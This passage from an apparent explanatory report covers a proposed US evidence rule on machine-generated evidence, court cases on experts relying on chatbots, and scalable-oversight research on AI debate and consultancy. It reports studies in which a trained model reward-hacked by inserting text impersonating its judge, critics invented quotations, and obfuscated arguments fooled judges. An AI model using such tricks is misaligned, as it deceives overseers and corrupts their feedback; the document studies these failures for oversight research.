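Critics also say the rule is hard to apply because nobody has clearly defined the technology. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free markets, objected that the term "machine-generated evidence" fit the committee's concern poorly. The new definition is narrower but still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A lawyer could argue that this includes a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's profits. The Justice Department uses a different definition of AI, and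 Shapiro pointed out that many common forensic tools combine AI with other software.

Other critics dislike the overlap with Rule 702. According to testimony for a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), readers would have to work out how language written for human witnesses applies to models and algorithms. "Sufficient facts or data", for example, could refer to the photographs used to train the program, the picture from the security camera, or both. The draft note helps by telling judges to consider the training data. Capra answers that separate standards would be worse, because the same program might then pass one test when an expert relied on it and fail another when a detective presented it. That is persuasive, particularly since judges have been using Rule 702 to exclude experts who cannot defend their software.

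The Washington Legal Foundation also feared that the August text would encourage unreliable evidence by letting parties avoid calling an expert. The May draft reduces that danger by ordinarily requiring one, but judges who are easily satisfied with a developer's own tests could often find the "exceptional circumstances" that excuse parties from the requirement.

### The October panels

In May the committee decided to hear from technical experts and practicing lawyers before publishing the redraft. The panels met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and also discussed a separate draft rule on deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images). *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software and that the committee appeared split.

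Both drafts now look unlikely to be adopted. Overley (2026) reported in Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* on November 3 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even before the panels, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The redraft would first need another round of public comment.

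### Experts who use AI

When a human expert relies on AI, a lawyer can at least ask what the expert did with it. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about how a trust was managed, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had typed, and he could not say which sources Copilot had used or how it worked. The judge entered the same question into Copilot more than once and got a different figure each time. He found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and did not trust the expert's calculations.

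A Delaware federal court reached a similar result in *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a dispute over eight patents. The damages expert used one program to score the patents' importance but could not explain how it calculated the scores. He did understand a second program, which used AI, but he gave equal weight to each of its inputs without saying why. One input was the number of inventors named on a patent, and the court doubted that this number indicated the patent's value. The expert therefore had to understand the software and also show that it measured something relevant.

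In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), by contrast, a New York federal court admitted testimony from an engineer who had used ChatGPT. He had already concluded from his own experience and analysis that a splitting maul, a tool for splitting logs, had a defective design. He then asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusion. The court saw little risk that using ChatGPT this way had made his method less reliable.

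The ruling seems right, but ChatGPT's agreement should not make the engineer more convincing. If ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever conclusion a user proposes, it is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. AI did cause harm in *Kohls v. Ellison*, where a federal court excluded an expert's declaration because he had used AI to help draft it and had not noticed that some of the citations were fabricated.

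The expert's prompts, the instructions typed into the system, can matter as much as the final answer. Suppose a chatbot's estimates of damages follow a bell curve around $1 million with a standard deviation of $100,000. An expert who asks ten times and reports only the highest answer will, on average, report about $1.15 million. Asking repeatedly resembles a lawyer's search for a sympathetic expert, but it takes only a few minutes, and there are no rejected experts who could reveal it. The other side could discover it only by seeing all ten answers.

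Baker Botts reports that only a handful of courts have ruled on whether an expert's AI prompts and related work can enter the record, and that they have used existing rules. The best argument for disclosure is that a prompt may be part of the expert's method, like the settings on a laboratory instrument. But federal civil procedure generally protects drafts of expert reports, and using a chatbot to improve a paragraph is closer to drafting. A court could reasonably order disclosure of the prompts behind a damages figure and refuse it for prompts that only changed the wording.

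Ontario may settle the matter with new court rules. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, describes a framework that would require parties to disclose the AI systems and prompts they used and how developers trained the systems. The framework also includes a process for admitting AI output in expert reports. The Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued, much like the US Justice Department, that existing law could deal with such evidence. In November 2026 the proposal was awaiting the attorney general's approval.

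## Courtroom designs tested on AI experts

Companies that develop AI face a version of the court's problem. They often train a system by rating its answers and adjusting it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a system writes a program too long for anyone to review properly, a rater may reward code that only looks right, and the system may learn to write more of it. *Scalable oversight* means finding ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check.

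To test such methods, researchers ask a judge to decide questions with help from AI systems that know more than the judge does. Unlike the questions in trials like *Saunders*, these have known answers, which the researchers hide from the judge so they can count how often the judge is right.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, a researcher takes a question with two possible answers and assigns each answer to one of two AI systems, usually copies of the same model. Each system argues for its answer, reads the other's argument and replies, typically for a few rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the transcript and picks an answer. If the researcher is also training the debaters, each becomes more likely to repeat whatever helped it win. The debaters correspond to the opposing experts at a trial. In some versions, one system answers the question and the other criticizes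 the answer, which is closer to an expert's report followed by a rebuttal.

In *consultancy*, a single system argues for one answer, and the judge can often question it before deciding. The researcher assigns it the wrong answer half the time, so it resembles a lone hired expert whose client has chosen the conclusion. In *open consultancy*, the system argues for whichever answer it rates as correct, so it is more like a court-appointed expert.

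A little arithmetic shows what a judge needs to do well under ordinary consultancy:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (chance of believing a right consultant − chance of believing a wrong one)

Suppose consultants are right half the time, and a judge believes them 80% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. The judge's accuracy is then 60%. If more persuasive consultants raise those figures to 95% and 85%, accuracy falls to 55%. Accuracy here depends only on the gap between the two figures, which jury researchers call sensitivity.

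If a judge always believes the consultant, the judge will be right half the time under ordinary consultancy. Under open consultancy, with a system that is right 75% of the time, the same judge will be right 75% of the time. Debate can therefore beat ordinary consultancy much more easily than open consultancy.

### The early experiments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In a small test, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two opposing programs chose them. The test did not include consultancy.

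In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who had read a long passage and human judges who had not. The judges answered questions about the passage correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many mistakes in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who had read the passage could have pointed to that evidence. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which opposed parties bring out facts that the decision-maker can verify.

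Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models in 2024. After debates about a hidden text, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the text nor any arguments. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate, because judges agreed with the consultants more often whether or not the consultants were right.

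Also in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge could not see the text, but the results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the whole problem. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters passing on facts the judge lacked, not from helping the judge reason. Courts need help with both facts and reasoning, as *Saunders* showed.

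### An expert who is usually right

In these consultancies the expert was wrong half the time, but in practice people consult an AI system because they expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when judges know that a system is correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, they got 55% right, little better than chance. After chatting with an AI model that was right on 75% of the questions, they got 71% right, significantly worse than the model alone.

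Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a sort of one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the planned test found no significant benefit overall. The arguments did seem to help on questions the model had got wrong. That evidence is weaker because Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison. However, Kenton's team had seen the same pattern with AI judges in 2024.

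The second experiment gave people more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Everyone first saw an AI model's answer and explanation, and half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% of them were likely to point a layperson in a useful direction.

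After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people treated any confirmation of a detail as support for the whole answer. Ten other people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment. Seeing the model's answer first doesn't seem to have helped much, though ten people are too few to show that it did harm.

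The models in these experiments are now several generations old and the methods were simple, but the result still points to a gap in the evidence for debate. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a leading model.

### Judges who check and judges who summarize

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy as its baseline, though with AI judges. One model solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, another copy of that model acted as a critic. It first decided whether it agreed with the solution, then argued for its view. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem.

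The researchers scored judges on a 100-point scale that gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
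|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The changes for the last two pairs could easily be due to chance.

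Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats what it says as a claim to check. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. The judges in those pairs also checked less once they had a critic, and often just summarized its objection as testimony. Because there were only five pairs, and both conditions failed together in two of them, the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

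Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. They became better at telling the two apart, whereas Levett and Kovera found that hearing an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical in general. The difference may be because this critic was free to agree, while a party's expert is hired to disagree. It may also be because a judge can test a program on a sample input, while a juror has no comparable way to test a claim about a confound. Both explanations are inferences, because Elasky and colleagues did not study jurors.

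Rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts, which were the same 94% to 99% of the time whether judges read the whole exchange or only the opening statements. A second consultant defending the solution did not close the gap either, at least on the programming problems, but one independent check did help.

### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 human judges across five conditions. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose an answer before and after reading.

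After a debate, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. After a consultancy in which the researchers assigned the consultant's answer, accuracy was essentially unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's improvement is less impressive because its participants began below chance and so had more room to improve. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about ten points, so their final accuracy was not clearly better than a coin toss. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but only weak evidence that people who read a debate end up reliable. It also does not fill the gap that Recchia and colleagues identified, because the consultants did not choose their own answers.

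Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The stronger AI judges were far more accurate than the human judges before and after the debates, probably because their training data included the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these judges already had much of the relevant information. They also acknowledge that the questions involved little multi-step reasoning and that no outside specialist had verified the answers.

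Carro and colleagues also tested panels. When they combined individual human verdicts after the debate and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people instead discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. This resembles the result from Salerno's student juries, most of which failed to agree on the better-supported verdict, although a ten-minute online discussion is a poor approximation of jury deliberation.

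When AI judges discussed their answers in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion there tended to spread the right answer. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions about whom to imitate, which may account for part of the difference.

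### Training debaters to win

The experiments since 2023 described so far mostly used existing models without training them further. But debate is meant as a training method, and training gives a model many chances to discover what will fool a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the only feedback. They had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

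With no critic, the system learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge, for example by announcing that the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern researchers call *reward hacking*.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and it received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The system's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. Developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so a method that gets worse after its peak is dangerous.

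Training did not make the critics honest. Kenton and colleagues told some of them to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, but this made no lasting difference. The critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations and typed their accusations in capital letters. In early trials without a word limit, they won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers limited them to 50–150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

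Something like the drift in Murrie's forensic psychologists is easier to see in the AI critics, because the researchers could watch the reward override the instructions. The parallel between the critics and the psychologists is an inference, and the critics had only their instructions and reward to guide them.

### Persuasion and truth

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, covering nearly 19,000 online conversations, in which AI systems and people tried to change someone's mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

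The debaters moved people's agreement with a UK policy position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Even after coaching, the debaters were less persuasive than the AI systems. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come mainly from the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This result and the verbose critics in Kenton's experiment suggest that length limits are an important safeguard when AI systems argue before a judge.

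These experiments measured changes of opinion on questions that have no answer key, so they don't show whether AI leads people toward the truth. If a system can convince 70% of listeners of a claim whether the claim is true or false, it is very persuasive, but its success in convincing someone is no evidence for the claim, because the likelihood ratio, in Goldman's terms, is 1.

Debate depends on whether the truth gives one of two equally skilled persuaders an advantage, and nobody measured that here. Khan's results suggest that it does when a debater can quote a text. But when Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly. A critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately, so getting a judge to accept the right answer is a different skill from knowing it.

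### A flaw that neither side can find

Even an honest and skilled opponent can lose to a false argument if it is long enough. Suppose an AI system, Alice, claims that a program is safe because each of its 100 parts works. One part has a fault, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, can find it. Under the original rules for debates of this kind, Bob must choose one part to dispute, and the judge examines only that part. If Bob chooses at random, 99% of the time the judge will find a working part and Alice will win with a false claim.

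This is an *obfuscated argument*. Bob may be sure that the program has a fault and still lose, because he can't say where it is. Such arguments appeared unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. Bob estimates how likely each part is to work and no longer has to find the fault. Alice must then choose a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part.

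In the example, Bob can say that each part is 99% likely to work. Alice doesn't know where the fault is either, so she can't show that any of his estimates is wrong. But if exactly one part in 100 is faulty, each part is 99% likely to work and the program is still sure to fail. Bob wins because Alice has not ruled out this possibility.

The rules disadvantage honest arguments that depend on every step. If all 100 parts work, Bob can give the same estimates, and Alice will struggle to show that 99% should have been 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest Alice can win to cases where she has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion would still hold if the probabilities of its steps changed slightly. She might run overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them. The rules reject some true claims to avoid accepting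 false ones, much as the burden of proof does.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of the idea. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a 26% chance of finding a mistake. After ten checks, his chance of having found one is about 95%.

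Suppose Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim. She might be wrong about only one of them, and checking one paper at random would find the error just 2% of the time. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, Bob can object that her argument is too fragile, and if he is right, she loses. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does, and that this holds for every question, whereas the earlier rules guaranteed it only on average.

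The Second Circuit similarly objected that Cabrera's conclusion might have depended on any one of his findings, though this comparison is also an inference. A cross-examiner who suspects an expert is wrong but can't find the mistake might do better to ask how many of the expert's assumptions would have to fail before the conclusion changed.

These proofs assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. Carro and colleagues note that if judges make systematic errors, a dishonest debater could steer the argument toward them. The proofs themselves can also be wrong. An early version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, which three of its current authors found and fixed.

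### How far the comparison with courts goes

The researchers make some of the comparisons with courts themselves. Carro and colleagues open with a trial lawyers' maxim that the case is won or lost in jury selection, and they treat their panels as a step toward juries for AI debates. Elasky and colleagues use a courtroom term when they say that a judge should not let a critic's objection become "testimony". The other comparisons are inferences from reading the two bodies of research together.

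AI debaters can practice on the judge. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's verdict eight times for each solution, adjusted the debaters accordingly, and repeated the process. A human expert learns more slowly what works, because experts testify in a limited number of cases and juries rarely explain their verdicts. This gives jurors some protection. An AI debater trained on verdicts will find a judge's weaknesses much faster than any witness could, and if many judges are copies of one model, they will all have the same weaknesses.

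Researchers can also repeat a debate, but a court can't rerun a trial before the same jury with Baccarelli testifying for the manufacturers. Carro and colleagues ran each debate twice with the order of the arguments reversed, to cancel out any advantage from speaking first or last. A laboratory could also have each debater argue the other side and see whether the judge still picked the same answer. If the judge sided with the same debater both times, the verdict would reflect skill more than truth.

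Human experts testify under oath, and colleagues who read the transcript may think less of them. Murrie's experiment showed that these restraints are weaker than courts hope, but an AI debater lacks even these unless its training supplies a substitute. Human experts also belong to fields whose other members formed their views at least partly independently. A judge who doubts a witness can ask what those colleagues think, and both the *Frye* test and Cheng's consensus rule rely on this.

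A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent expert. If two models each missed 10% of serious flaws, and did so independently, both would miss the same flaw 1% of the time. Two copies that always miss the same flaws would do so 10% of the time, and the judge would hear two confident experts agree. Goldman would call the second copy a non-discriminating reflector, meaning that it agrees with the first whether or not the first is right.

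Copies can still be useful critics. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the same models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems scored 76% to 91% when they judged whether a solution was right. A copy can therefore catch a slip in reasoning, but it is less likely to catch a false belief that both copies learned in training. Using models from different developers would help, but only as far as their training differs.

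The judges' tasks also differ. Most of the AI experiments used short texts and questions with two possible answers, or problems a computer could check. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work less well on questions with no objective answer, and many legal questions are less objective than mathematics but more objective than matters of opinion. On the other hand, a juror hears an expert for hours, with a lawyer's help, and can compare the testimony with the rest of the evidence.

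Courts and developers also need different things from a judge. A developer who trains a system on a million verdicts can tolerate some wrong ones, provided they don't all err in the same direction, because the system learns from the overall pattern. A plaintiff gets only one verdict, so a method that raised a judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% could be a great success in training but would still decide one case in five wrongly. Rule 707, if courts ever adopted it, would apply to evidence in individual trials, where average accuracy would not be enough.
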